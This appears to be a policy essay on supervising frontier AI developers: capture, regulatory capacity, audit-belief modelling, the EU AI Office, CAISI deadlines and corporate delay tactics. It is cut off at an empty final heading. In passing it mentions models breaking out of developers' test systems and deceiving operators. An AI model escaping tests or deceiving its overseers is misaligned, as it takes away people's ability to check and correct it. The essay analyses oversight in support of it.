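Supervisors of an AI developer might read its evaluation results, samples of its models' written reasoning, and logs of how staff use unreleased models. They might repeat a surprising test, or test a version of a model that the company hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. They could do the most sensitive work on the company's premises to avoid creating a second copy of the weights that could be stolen. Continuous contact would help most with models used internally, because developers concentrate their safety tests around public releases, but a model that writes code for its successor could do damage long before any release.

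Supervising the five to ten American frontier developers that Ball and Ramakrishnan counted would take 75 to 200 people at the Federal Reserve's level of staffing. Fees on the developers could pay for these supervisors, as is common in finance.

### Wills's argument for supervising AI developers

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills recommends supervising an industry only if no other approach can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. He believes frontier AI meets all three conditions.

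He thinks fixed rules wouldn't work because the technology changes quickly and the gravest risks are still speculative. Schuett and colleagues give similar reasons for starting with broad principles. Lawsuits come after the harm and are poorly suited to risks to a whole society, such as the misuse of a model to develop weapons. Supervisors can learn first and tighten their demands later.

Opponents can fairly answer that governments have hardly tried the alternatives. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and Ball's private certifiers could also adapt. Supervision also needs fixed rules. Wills's scheme would prohibit companies from activities such as training a model with more than a certain amount of computing unless they submitted to supervision, so it would share the weaknesses of other computing thresholds.

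Whether the aim outweighs the dangers of discretion depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. If a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, a few arbitrary decisions by officials seem tolerable. But the benefits come from preventing harms that Wills calls mostly speculative, while abuse of discretion is a familiar problem. The officials who tried to cut Anthropic off from federal work and from military contractors would have had much more leverage if their colleagues had sat in its meetings and could have delayed its models.

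Wills would have supervisors start by spreading good safety practices among developers and reserve delays, forced changes and loss of a licence for serious risks. This protects developers only while the government shows restraint, and courts could provide a firmer limit. The advocacy group ARI has proposed that government officials examine AI developers and be able to issue emergency orders, subject to prompt review by a judge. Such a review would be quicker than the six months Anthropic waited for a final ruling, although the judge would still have to decide how much to trust the supervisors' technical opinion.

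Wills points to aviation, nuclear power and medicines as evidence on whether supervision could succeed, since companies in those industries also know more than officials do. But those industries have better-established ways of measuring danger than AI does. A nuclear engineer can estimate how often a reactor core is likely to suffer damage, but nobody can give a comparable figure for how often a model will deceive its operators. Supporters of supervision say this strengthens their case, since a fixed rule would need the same missing knowledge. They are probably right about the rule, but a supervisor who can't measure a danger will still find it hard to justify a delay that costs a company billions. Governments may also struggle to hire people able to do the job.

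### What officials do with discretion

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether officials or a fixed rule should decide which factories to inspect. The law was strict, and officials could close a plant or cut off its utilities, but they had too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the regulations required. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to inspect some plants more often.

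The trial covered 960 highly polluting plants, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary of its design by J-PAL, a research centre that runs such experiments. The researchers randomly chose 481 plants for extra inspections and left 479 under the usual system. Each plant in the first group got at least one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. Officials had no say in where the extra visits went. The number of inspections more than doubled.

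Compliance rose only slightly. Under the usual system, officials had inspected half of the plants less than once a year and visited those they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters. Duflo and colleagues used the trial's results to model how officials choose which plants to inspect, and simulated alternatives. In the simulation, inspections assigned by officials reduced pollution three times as much as random ones, even though officials had poor information about which plants were polluting. Better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

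Inspections seem to have more effect in the United States. Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions*, found that plants there cut their air emissions by 15% on average after an inspection. American plants may have had more reason to expect a penalty.

With only a handful of AI developers, officials could visit them all, but would still have to choose what to examine at each. The advantage of informed judgment probably carries over to that choice, because an official who knows a company well can guess where it is cutting corners. A few random checks would still be worthwhile, since a company could learn to predict an official's habits.

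Finding faults is only part of a supervisor's job. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups in California, grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. It invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that supervisors had known about many of the bank's weaknesses. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors lowered its rating in the summer of 2022 and began drafting an agreement that would commit it to fixing its problems. More than seven months later, they still hadn't delivered it. They stayed on the second level of the pyramid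 even though the bank kept ignoring them.

Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and collect more proof before acting, although no written policy required this. The review came from Michael Barr, the central bank's head of supervision, who was criticising an approach his predecessor had favoured. That is a reason for some caution about the review's explanation, but the 31 open warnings are harder to dispute.

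A fixed trigger might have forced the supervisors to act, depending on the trigger. American law already requires regulators to intervene when a bank's capital falls below certain levels, but Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital stayed above them, partly because the rules let it leave out losses on bonds it hadn't sold. A deadline would have worked better. For example, if a company hadn't repaired a serious fault within 90 days, officials would have to move to the next level of enforcement unless a senior colleague gave written reasons for waiting. The EPA's deadlines for high-priority violators work similarly. Supervisors would still have discretion over what to look for, where the Gujarat results suggest it is most valuable, but less discretion over whether to act on what they find.

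### How capture happens

Economists first used "capture" mainly for regulators that protected established companies from competition, but the term now has a broader meaning. Money is one cause of capture, since an examiner who hopes for a job at the company she oversees, at several times her current salary, has a reason not to offend it. Familiarity can also cause capture, because an official who spends every week with clever, likeable people who sincerely believe they are careful may come to see the risks as they do.

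Relational enforcement is vulnerable to capture because the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage capture. The Australian study of 96 regulators found that agencies prosecuted less when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept seeing the same companies, and when many inspectors had worked in the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that theories of cooperation and theories of capture both predict this. Repeated contact gives each side a reason to treat the other well, but also time to find out whether the other can be corrupted. Police corruption is similarly more common in squads that deal for years with illegal gambling or prostitution than among detectives who investigate robberies. A team recruited from the AI industry to supervise a single developer would have all the features that the Australian study linked to fewer prosecutions.

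Discretion makes capture easier because a captured official can help a company without breaking a rule, by deciding that a weakness isn't serious. Supervisors also promise confidentiality so that companies will talk freely, which prevents outsiders from comparing what an official knew with what she did. Abolishing discretion and confidentiality would remove these dangers, but it would also remove most of the reasons for having supervisors.

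Federal and state examiners take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule, so a bank's examiner changes for reasons unrelated to the bank's health. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) to compare the examiners' leniency. They found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did, and that more banks failed where state examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts.

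Agarwal and his colleagues found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at banks. They attributed the difference to state examiners' concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to the agencies' resources. If the same is true of AI, the greater danger may be officials who go easy on a developer because their government wants the country to lead in the technology. A ban on taking jobs in the industry would not change their minds, because they would believe they were acting in the public interest.

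### Remedies for capture

Regulators in banking and nuclear power have developed several defences. One is to rotate supervisors to another company, usually after no more than five years. Rotation weakens the relationship less than one might expect. By the earlier calculation, an official starting a five-year posting values a company's future candour at about 12 times what that candour is worth to her in one quarter, compared with 19 times for an official who stays indefinitely. This multiple falls as her posting nears its end, so a company would want to meet her successor well before she left.

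A cooling-off period bars a supervisor, for several years, from joining a company she has overseen. It addresses leniency that comes from hoping for a job there, but not from friendship or national pride, and it might deter the engineers an AI regulator needs to hire.

Cross-firm examinations look more promising for AI. In these, officials ask every company the same question at the same time, such as how it protects its model weights. Bank regulators used them more after the 2008 financial crisis, when critics complained that supervisors had watched each bank closely but missed the risks that arose between banks. An official will find it harder to excuse one developer's weak security when her colleagues have just seen how four others protect their models. Officials can make this comparison without an agreed standard of safety, which doesn't exist for AI, but it fails if all the developers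 are equally careless.

Another defence is to have more than one overseer, as American banks do. ARI's proposal includes a version of this, in which private verifiers check developers under government supervision. Developers would choose some of the verifiers, but in the final phase the government would assign one to each area of risk. The assigned verifiers would have less reason to please developers, who couldn't choose them.

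Ayres and Braithwaite prefer to bring in a third party, which they call tripartism. A public interest group, such as a trade union for workplace safety, would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations between officials and the company, and have the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. It could also punish officials who failed to act, for example by exposing them. Braithwaite still thinks that money will corrupt regulation without such a third party. Because the group might also be captured, he and Ayres want rival groups, and rival candidates within each group, ready to replace it.

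Tripartism is difficult to reconcile with the secrecy that frontier AI sometimes needs. In the hospital-network case, the company would have been slower to phone the official if a campaigning group had been on the call. The group could instead read the file after the repair. That would be too late to affect how the official handled this fault, but she would know that somebody would read the next file too.

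## What depends on a regulator's capacity

Regulatory capacity is the people, technical skill, access to companies' models, legal powers, budget and political backing that a regulator has. Some regulators have too little of it to step in, unlike Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, who had the staff and legal powers but waited. Fines don't deter companies if officials can't find or prove breaches, and a company has little reason to confide in an official who can't understand what it tells her.

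### What each kind of enforcement needs

| Part of capacity | Rule-based enforcement | Relational enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | Enough to find breaches and take companies to court | Enough for the same officials to stay with each company for years |
| **Technical skill** | To write precise duties and prove breaches | To notice what a company's account leaves out |
| **Access to models** | To check the test results a company reports | To follow up what a company discloses |
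| **Legal powers** | Penalties that exceed the gain from a breach | Powers in reserve, which make good standing worth having |
| **Budget** | Lawyers who can match the company's | Salaries that keep experienced officials |
| **Political backing** | To fine a popular or powerful company | To keep promises of leniency and confidentiality |

Rule-based enforcement needs little skill when a duty is easy to check, such as publishing a safety framework, but only a specialist can show that a developer ran a test for biological-weapons risk badly. Relational enforcement needs specialists from the start. It can work without some formal rights of access, because a company in good standing may offer to show its model, but the official still needs the expertise to understand what the company shows her.

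Strength in one part of a regulator's capacity doesn't make up for the lack of another, as Jamaica found when it set up an Office of Utilities Regulation in 1997. *Embedding Regulatory Autonomy* (Stirton and Lodge, 2002) describes how Britain's development agency gave half a million pounds for a two-year project to build up the Office, which included staff training and the loan of an economist from the British telecoms regulator for 18 months. But the law gave the Office authority only over "approved organisations", and nobody had ever approved one, so the Office could only advise the minister. Its money was supposed to come from a levy on the same organisations, and the telephone monopoly, Cable & Wireless, declined to pay. The legislature didn't fix the law until 2000, when the British project was ending.

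Stirton and Lodge also count a regulator's ties to companies and other public bodies as part of its capacity. In 1997, Caribbean ministers agreed on a common strategy for dealing with Cable & Wireless, which probably gave each small government more leverage than it had alone.

### Should weak regulators use simple rules?

A common argument is that weak regulators should rely on simple fixed rules, because officials with no discretion need less judgment and have fewer favours to sell. The best-known support for this view comes from comparisons of privatised telephone companies. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) covers Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. A telephone network is costly to build and has no other use, so once it is built, the government can force prices below what the company needs to recover its costs.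 Investors who expect this won't build the network.

Levy and Spiller found that many kinds of regulation worked, provided something restrained officials from acting arbitrarily. In Britain the courts provided that restraint. According to Spiller and Vogelsang's *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector* (1994), the courts' tradition of upholding contracts kept the regulatory system credible even when regulators and government officials changed. A country without such restraints might have to adopt inflexible rules to win investors' trust, or keep the telephone company in public ownership.

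Jamaica chose the inflexible option for its telephone company. The 1988 licences ran for 25 years and guaranteed the company an after-tax return of 17.5% to 20% on shareholders' capital. Spiller, in *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization*, contrasts this with Argentina, which left its government enormous discretion when it sold its telephone network and attracted only three serious outside buyers. Chile limited officials' discretion through a detailed law when it privatised its electricity companies. Spiller and Sampson, in *Regulation, institutions and commitment*, call the Jamaican arrangement "second-best", a practical response to the country's institutions, and report that telephone service improved.

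Spiller had warned that a later government might be tempted to reopen licences with such generous terms, and in 1999 the company agreed to give up its monopoly in stages. By then the government had licensed satellite operators that bypassed the company's network, and an American regulator had ordered a steep cut in what the company earned from incoming calls. Stirton and Lodge argue that the monopoly's legal basis had always been doubtful because it rested on an 1893 statute. They also point out that Jamaica's new safeguards relied mainly on legislation and a public agency, whereas Levy and Spiller's analysis would have predicted contracts. One defence of that analysis is that Jamaica's institutions had grown stronger in the meantime. If so, a government can build regulatory capacity within a few years, and advice that assumes a weak regulator will stay weak soon goes out of date.

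The telephone studies are about governments too weak to bind themselves. They are less useful for understanding regulators with too few staff to catch a company, which is the more common worry with AI. Rigid licences protected Cable & Wireless from the Jamaican state, but they did not help the state find out what the company was doing. Most AI developers also have less reason to fear expropriation, because a company that sells a model worldwide depends less on any one government than a telephone company does. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that some of this fear remains.

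The opposite argument is that a weak regulator needs companies' cooperation more than a strong one does, because it can't force them to hand over information and persuasion takes fewer staff than prosecution. A recent case gives this some support. Financial Express reported in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the European Commission about security incidents before making them public, so a small office learned early of events that its own inspectors would probably have missed. But the Commission was about to gain the power to fine the companies, which may have motivated them more than goodwill did.

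Both arguments are partly right. Simple rules suit a weak regulator when outsiders can see a breach, but when only the company can see it, a simple rule needs inspectors as much as a complicated one does. Cooperation can give the regulator some information about hidden conduct, but the hypothetical developer in the earlier examples kept its side of the relationship only if the regulator noticed at least 53% of breaches. Both approaches therefore need a real chance that the regulator will check, and companies will judge for themselves how large that chance is.

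### The capacity trap

*Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2025) models how a company forms a view of its inspector when it doesn't know the inspector's capacity. The inspector is one of two types. An able inspector chooses how hard to try, and trying harder makes an audit more likely, but obstacles such as missing information can still prevent it. A constrained inspector can only manage a low, fixed rate of audits. Some companies always comply, while others break the rules whenever they gain from it. In each period both sides see whether an audit took place and whether it found anything.

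An illustration with invented numbers shows what the company learns from silence. Suppose that an able inspector trying its hardest audits with a probability of 0.5 in each period, and a constrained one with a probability of 0.1. The company starts out thinking there is a 0.2 chance that its inspector is constrained. It therefore expects an audit with probability

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.42

Then a period passes without an audit. A constrained inspector misses a period with probability 0.9 and an able one with probability 0.5, so by Bayes' rule the chance that the inspector is constrained becomes

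(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.31

The company repeats this calculation after every silent period.

| Silent periods in a row | Chance that the inspector is constrained | Expected chance of an audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

The same reasoning applies to the developer that gains €200 million by skipping an evaluation. Suppose an audit discovers the breach nine times in ten, and a developer that is caught loses the gain and pays the AI Act's top fine of €900 million. Skipping the evaluation is profitable if the chance of an audit is below about 20%, which is 200 / (0.9 × 1,100). The developer complies through four silent periods and stops after the fifth.

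The inspector hasn't changed during those five periods. If it is able to audit, it has been trying its hardest all along, and once it expects violations it has every reason to continue. But another missed audit strengthens the company's belief that the inspector is unable to audit. Lukyanov calls this combination of maximum effort and weak deterrence a capacity trap. He proves that, under stated conditions on payoffs and beliefs, a long enough run of periods without an audit always produces it.

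In this example, an able inspector would go five periods without an audit only about 3% of the time, compared with 59% for a constrained one. Most inspectors caught in the trap therefore really are constrained. But about one in six of these five-period gaps would come from an able inspector by chance, and the company can't tell which kind of inspector it is facing.

A single clean audit after five periods without one would raise the developer's estimate of the chance of another from 0.17 to 0.31, enough for it to comply again. The audit would also make the inspector more confident that the developer is honest, which can weaken the developer's reason to keep trying. If more periods then passed without an audit, the developer's estimate would fall again.

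The consistency of audit rates across inspectors matters as well as the average. Suppose the government gives the constrained inspector some shared staff, so that it audits with probability 0.3, and funds them by cutting the able inspector's rate to 0.45. The expected chance of an audit still starts at 0.42, but after five periods without an audit it has fallen only to 0.38, because the absence of audits is now much weaker evidence about which type the inspector is. This is a reason for an AI regulator to guarantee every developer some minimum of attention before funding a few deep investigations.

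Lukyanov's model has limits that matter for AI. It assumes that a finding ends the relationship between company and inspector, which fits losing a licence better than paying a fine and carrying on. This gives the company more to lose, so one that values the future may comply for longer than the simple comparison suggests. The main result also applies only to particular histories, such as an unbroken run of missed audits, and Lukyanov doesn't show that regulators usually have such histories. In one of his examples, with a discount factor of 0.9, his proof guarantees the trap only after 575 silent periods. A company might start violating much sooner, but he doesn't prove that it would.

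The developer must also be able to see whether an audit has happened. It knows whether officials have asked to test its model, but not whether anyone has read the report it sent them.

### When examiners leave

*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) tests whether companies behave differently when their regulator loses capacity. It studies American thrifts, savings institutions that mainly made home loans. In 1983 the office that supervised thrifts in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, mostly because Dallas had a better airport. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned instead of moving. Only two field supervisors remained to watch nearly 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles.

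The rules did not change, and they were the same for thrifts across the country. Yet federally chartered thrifts in the five states raised their riskier property investments, previously about 7.5% of total assets, by 3.5 to 5 percentage points compared with thrifts in other districts. The growth stopped in 1986, after ten other districts had lent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks of intensive inspections. The local economy is an unlikely explanation, because commercial banks in the same states, which had a different supervisor, showed no such pattern.

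This is strong evidence that a written rule becomes much less effective when the people who enforce it leave. It is also some evidence about which staff matter. Thrift examiners checked the books for technical breaches and had no authority to judge whether a loan was sound, while supervisors could use discretion and press a thrift's directors to change course. It was the supervisors who resigned in large numbers, but the number of examinations also fell, so the study can't fully separate the effects of the two losses.

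The published version of the study, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), adds that thrifts with less oversight were more likely to fail and that their failures cost more, partly because officials took longer to close insolvent ones. Similarly, *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* found that when an American bank regulator closed field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks nearby.

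Thrifts in the 1980s had thin capital and new freedom to make risky loans, so a healthier industry might have reacted less to looser oversight. But the thrifts stood to gain only loans from it, while an AI developer may see a lead over its rivals at stake.

### A reputation for acting

A regulator's capacity also affects companies through what they see happen to others. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed 217 American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996, using the mills' monthly reports of their discharges into rivers. Regulators inspected each mill about once a year and penalized few of the violations they learned of.

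Shimshack and Ward found that one additional fine on a mill cut the violation rate across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect was almost as strong on mills that hadn't been fined as on the mill that had. They attribute this to the regulator's reputation. Mills didn't know how willing their regulator was to punish, and they learned this when a neighbour was fined. A regulator with money for only one case can therefore deter a whole industry, provided the other firms hear about it.

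Formal notices and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection had much less effect than an extra fine. This poses a problem for the enforcement pyramid, which relies on warning letters to get companies to comply before a fine becomes necessary. The problem is smaller if a letter only works when companies have seen letters lead to fines.

The mills reported their own discharges, so they might have hidden violations after seeing a neighbour fined. But Shimshack and Ward found no sign that reports changed when an inspector was present, and deliberate misreporting could send an employee to prison. AI developers have no equivalent of a monthly discharge figure, and a fine might lead them to conceal problems as well as avoid them. There are also very few frontier developers, and each would study the first large fine on a rival, which should help a regulator's reputation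 spread.

In the capacity trap, a company learns about the regulator's ability to act only from its own audits. If developers could also see each other's clean audits, every inspection would give all of them evidence that the regulator can act. A regulator that announces only its fines loses this benefit. It would do better to publish how many evaluations it has carried out, even if it keeps the results confidential.

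### The European AI Office

The European AI Office has strong legal powers but, so far, a modest staff. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The EU then announced 38 more staff as enforcement began in August, Financial Express reported. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* describes a plan to hire 53 more people, some of whom may be among the 38. Their work would include managing a regulatory sandbox, where AI products are tried out under supervision.

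At the Federal Reserve's ratio of 15 to 20 people for each of the largest banks, 40 safety staff could cover two companies. The AI Office doesn't try to supervise developers continuously, so it can assign fewer people to each, but its duties cover dozens of model providers. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That would be enough for eight to ten companies at the Federal Reserve's ratio.

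The number of staff matters less if they can test models themselves. Since August the Office has been able to demand access to a model, where previously it could only ask. Access is useful only if the Office has somewhere safe to run the tests, particularly for models that have already broken out of their developers' own test systems. The Commission is building secure test environments for the most advanced models and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to the German trade site etailment. Until these environments work, officials will have to rely heavily on what developers report.

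The Office can also borrow capacity, as the thrift supervisors did in 1986. The EU's cybersecurity agency supports the Commission department that includes the Office, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to its Mythos model. A new online tool lets employees report violations confidentially, and it costs far less than placing an official in every laboratory.

The Office sent formal requests for information within weeks of gaining the power to enforce them, which showed developers that it was paying attention. But if developers respond as the paper mills did, letters alone will do little to establish the Office's reputation, and the first fine will do much more.

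### The American evaluator and its deadline

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models that developers submit voluntarily. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would make these evaluations compulsory for the most capable models. Under the proposal, CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release. If it missed a deadline set by law, for instance because it had too few people, the developer could release the model without penalty.

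Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on this blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that the rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest". Suppose CAISI had four teams, each evaluation took six weeks, and the deadline were eight weeks. If five developers each submitted one model a quarter, four teams would normally be enough. But if all five submitted in the same week, the fifth evaluation couldn't start until week six or finish until week twelve, so the fifth model would go out untested in week eight. Because CAISI can't block a release, the blueprint relies on two other safeguards: developers must publish CAISI's findings and their response, and they remain liable for severe harms. The fifth developer would have no findings to publish, which would leave only liability, and that applies after the harm is done.

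The deadline in OpenAI's proposal has a reasonable motive, since without one an underfunded agency could hold up useful products indefinitely, and a hostile government could do so on purpose. The blueprint would also introduce compulsory evaluations only once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. This condition protects the system at launch, but not in a later year when Congress cuts the budget or several developers release models at once.

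Khan suggests a time-limited extension in place of automatic permission. In the example, four extra weeks would be enough to finish the fifth evaluation. A limited extension still prevents endless delay, so it serves most of the deadline's purpose. A week after OpenAI, Anthropic went further and proposed tests like those for aircraft, after which the government could block or reverse a release. That would give CAISI a power to hold in reserve, and so more scope for a relationship in which developers have something to lose.

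A regulator needs more than money to build capacity. A draft bill in the House of Representatives implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. According to Khan, testing a finished model is fairly cheap, but experts who could work for the developers and computing facilities cleared for secret material are expensive. American agencies hold classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that no company has, but CAISI's staff need security clearances and formal channels to use it. Some of the necessary science is also missing, such as an agreed way to measure how close a model is to escaping human control. The blueprint would have CAISI develop that measure with the companies whose models it would assess. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but wants published methods, independent checks and a final decision by the public body.

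The default when a regulator misses a deadline also affects how much capacity developers want it to have. The hypothetical developer's €200 million gain from an early release is more than the House draft would give CAISI for a year. If a missed deadline delayed release, developers would have good reason to support a larger budget or pay fees for more evaluators. They have much less reason to do so if release is automatic, because an understaffed evaluator then saves them time.

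## How developers outlast or get around regulators

A developer gains time when its evaluator misses a deadline, and it can also cause delay by contesting a case for years. It outlasts a regulator when it remains subject to a rule but delays the penalty so long that the penalty no longer deters. It gets around a regulator by changing something that enforcement depends on, for example by keeping a model out of a market, training it just below a legal threshold, or persuading a higher authority to change the law. More staff and faster courts help against delay, but not once Congress has cancelled the law.

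### What delay is worth

The hypothetical developer gains €200 million by skipping an evaluation and faces a top fine of €900 million under the AI Act, so it complies if it thinks the chance of punishment is above about 22%. This assumes it pays the fine immediately. If the fine is due in seven years and the developer can earn 10% a year on its money, it needs to set aside only about €462 million now (900/1.1⁷). It then complies only if it thinks the chance of punishment is above about 43%.

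| Years until the fine | What €900 million is worth today | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €900 million | 22% |
| 3 | €676 million | 30% |
| 7 | €462 million | 43% |
| 14 | €237 million | 84% |

If the fine came after 16 years, even certain punishment wouldn't deter the developer. The discount rate also matters a great deal. A developer whose investors expect 20% a year would value the fine, if paid after seven years, at only about €251 million, so the chance of punishment would have to be about 80% to deter it.

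Growth can cancel this advantage. If the Commission calculates the 3% ceiling from turnover just before it imposes the fine, a developer growing by 10% a year faces a ceiling of about €1.75 billion after seven years, which is worth €900 million today. Frontier developers have been growing much faster. But the Commission does not have to raise the actual fine in step with the ceiling.

Delay helps a developer most when the breach continues in the meantime. Suppose the developer saves €200 million a year by running its models without a required safeguard. Seven years of savings are worth about €974 million today, so the developer profits from the breach even if it is certain to pay the full €900 million at the end.

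Litigation weakens rule-based enforcement more than relational enforcement, because an official who relies on a relationship doesn't have to wait for proof. But she is more vulnerable to stalling. A company that keeps talking and makes a new offer whenever she loses patience can stay in good standing for years, possibly until she changes jobs.

### The Google Shopping case

The EU's case over Google's price-comparison service involved both stalled talks and long litigation. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €2.42 billion for abusing dominance as search engine* (2017), from 2008 Google placed its own service at or near the top of its search results in European countries and pushed rival services down the page. One rival was Foundem, a British site run by the married couple Shivaun and Adam Raff, who complained to regulators in London, Washington and Brussels.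 The Commission opened its investigation in November 2010.

After an initial investigation of Google, European Commission officials spent about two years trying to settle. According to a Commission fact sheet (2017), Google offered three sets of legally binding commitments, the last in February 2014, when it promised to show rivals' results next to its own. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2014) objected that rivals would need a lot of money to bid for those places, and that only sites that already had enough traffic could take part. French and German ministers also criticised the plan. Joaquín Almunia, the competition commissioner, announced in September 2014 that he had run out of time, according to BloombergQuint's *Google's Decade of Antitrust Battles With the European Union*.

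His successor, Margrethe Vestager, took over that November and charged Google the following April. If Google was hoping to outlast Almunia, the regulator who replaced him was tougher. Vestager fined it €2.42 billion in June 2017. The EU's lower court upheld the fine in 2021, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-48/22 P* (2024) ended the case in September 2024, nearly 14 years after it began.

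Google benefited from the delay, though it wasn't solely responsible for it. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, said in 2015 that Google's rivals, some governments and other commissioners had put political pressure on officials to reject the settlements.

By the time of the fine, traffic to Google's service had grown 45-fold in the United Kingdom and 35-fold in Germany since the conduct began there. The Commission found that traffic to some rival sites had suddenly dropped by 85% in the United Kingdom and by up to 92% in Germany. Foundem closed in 2016, a year before the fine. *The Real Reason Foundem Foundered*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, disputes that Google caused its failure, but the traffic figures don't depend on what happened to one site. The Raffs' damages case was due to begin only in the first half of 2026, according to the BBC's *We took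 on Google and they were forced to pay out £2bn* (2024).

Google got most of the financial benefit of delay before 2017. Discounted at 10% a year, the fine was worth about €1.3 billion when the investigation opened. The Commission offset some of this benefit by taking the length of the breach into account when it set the fine. Appeals to the Court of Justice don't normally suspend a decision, so the later years delayed a final ruling more than they delayed compliance. Google changed how it displayed shopping results in 2017 and told the BBC that the new system had sent billions of clicks to more than 800 comparison services. The Raffs think its conduct is still anticompetitive.

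A more precise rule has since made such cases faster. The Digital Markets Act, a 2022 EU law on the largest platforms, forbids them from ranking their own services above competitors' services. The Commission opened a case against Google under it in March 2024 and fined the company in July 2026, 28 months later. The Shopping case took 79 months to reach the same stage. The comparison somewhat overstates the new law's effect, because by then the Commission knew Google's search engine well and had won in court.

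Even 28 months is a long time in AI, and a case as slow as Google Shopping, which took 79 months, would be nearly pointless. If a regulator had opened a case about GPT-2 in 2019, the year OpenAI released it, and taken as long, the fine would have arrived in 2026, when hardly anyone still used the model.

### When a larger penalty buys resistance

Delay is one of several ways to wear down an enforcer. In *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, a 2001 working paper published as a journal article in 2003, Glaeser and Shleifer also list intimidation, complaints to an official's superiors, attacks on her character and donations to her political opponents. They call all of these, including delay, subversion of justice, whether or not they are legal.

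In their model, an enforcer gets a benefit *B* from enforcing the law, perhaps because it helps her career or because she is honest. The company can make enforcement cost her an amount *A*. Once *A* reaches *B*, she gives up, so the company causes exactly that much trouble, at a cost to itself of *X*. If the fine is larger than *X*, the company pays for subversion instead of paying the fine. In the notation of the deterrence condition, the company complies only when

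*p* × (the smaller of *f* and *X*) > *g*

Suppose the hypothetical developer could fight off a fine for €300 million. Raising the fine from €900 million to €9 billion would then not affect whether it complies. With either fine, it complies only if the chance of having to pay for the fight is above 67%.

The model therefore supports modest fines for duties that are easy to check. Suppose skipping an evaluation saves a developer €200 million, and a regulator catches the omission 40% of the time. A serious accident follows 10% of the time without the evaluation and 6% of the time with it. The regulator's fine has to be at least €500 million to deter the developer (200/0.4). A court that punishes only careless companies, and only after an accident, needs a penalty of €2 billion (200/0.10). If the court makes every company pay after an accident, it needs €5 billion (200/0.04), because care reduces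 the chance of paying by only four percentage points. If resisting a penalty costs €1 billion, only the regulator's fine works. If it costs less than €500 million, no fine works, and Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that having no rule is better than having one that companies spend money subverting.

They used the model to explain why the United States turned from lawsuits to regulatory agencies between 1887 and 1917. Railroads and factories had grown much larger and did far more damage, but the cost of influencing a court had not risen in proportion. By one estimate they cite, families of workers killed on the job received eight months' pay on average, and about 40% received nothing.

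*X* can be hard to interpret because the working paper has the company spend it before knowing whether anyone will punish it, while the formula fits a company that waits until somebody catches it. A developer that had to spend €300 million in advance to gain €200 million from skipping an evaluation would do better to run the evaluation. Advance spending makes sense for a company that expects to resist many rules, because the same lobbyists and political allies can help against all of them. This is one reason to expect more advance spending from large companies.

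*Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* objects that companies can subvert regulators as well as courts, so neither is better in general. This objection matters particularly for frontier AI, where a few very rich companies deal with a few officials. Relational enforcement gives a company less to resist, since penalties such as slow replies to its letters are too minor to justify funding a political campaign. But an official with wide discretion can't answer a minister's order to relent by saying that the statute leaves her no choice.

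### Keeping products out of a market

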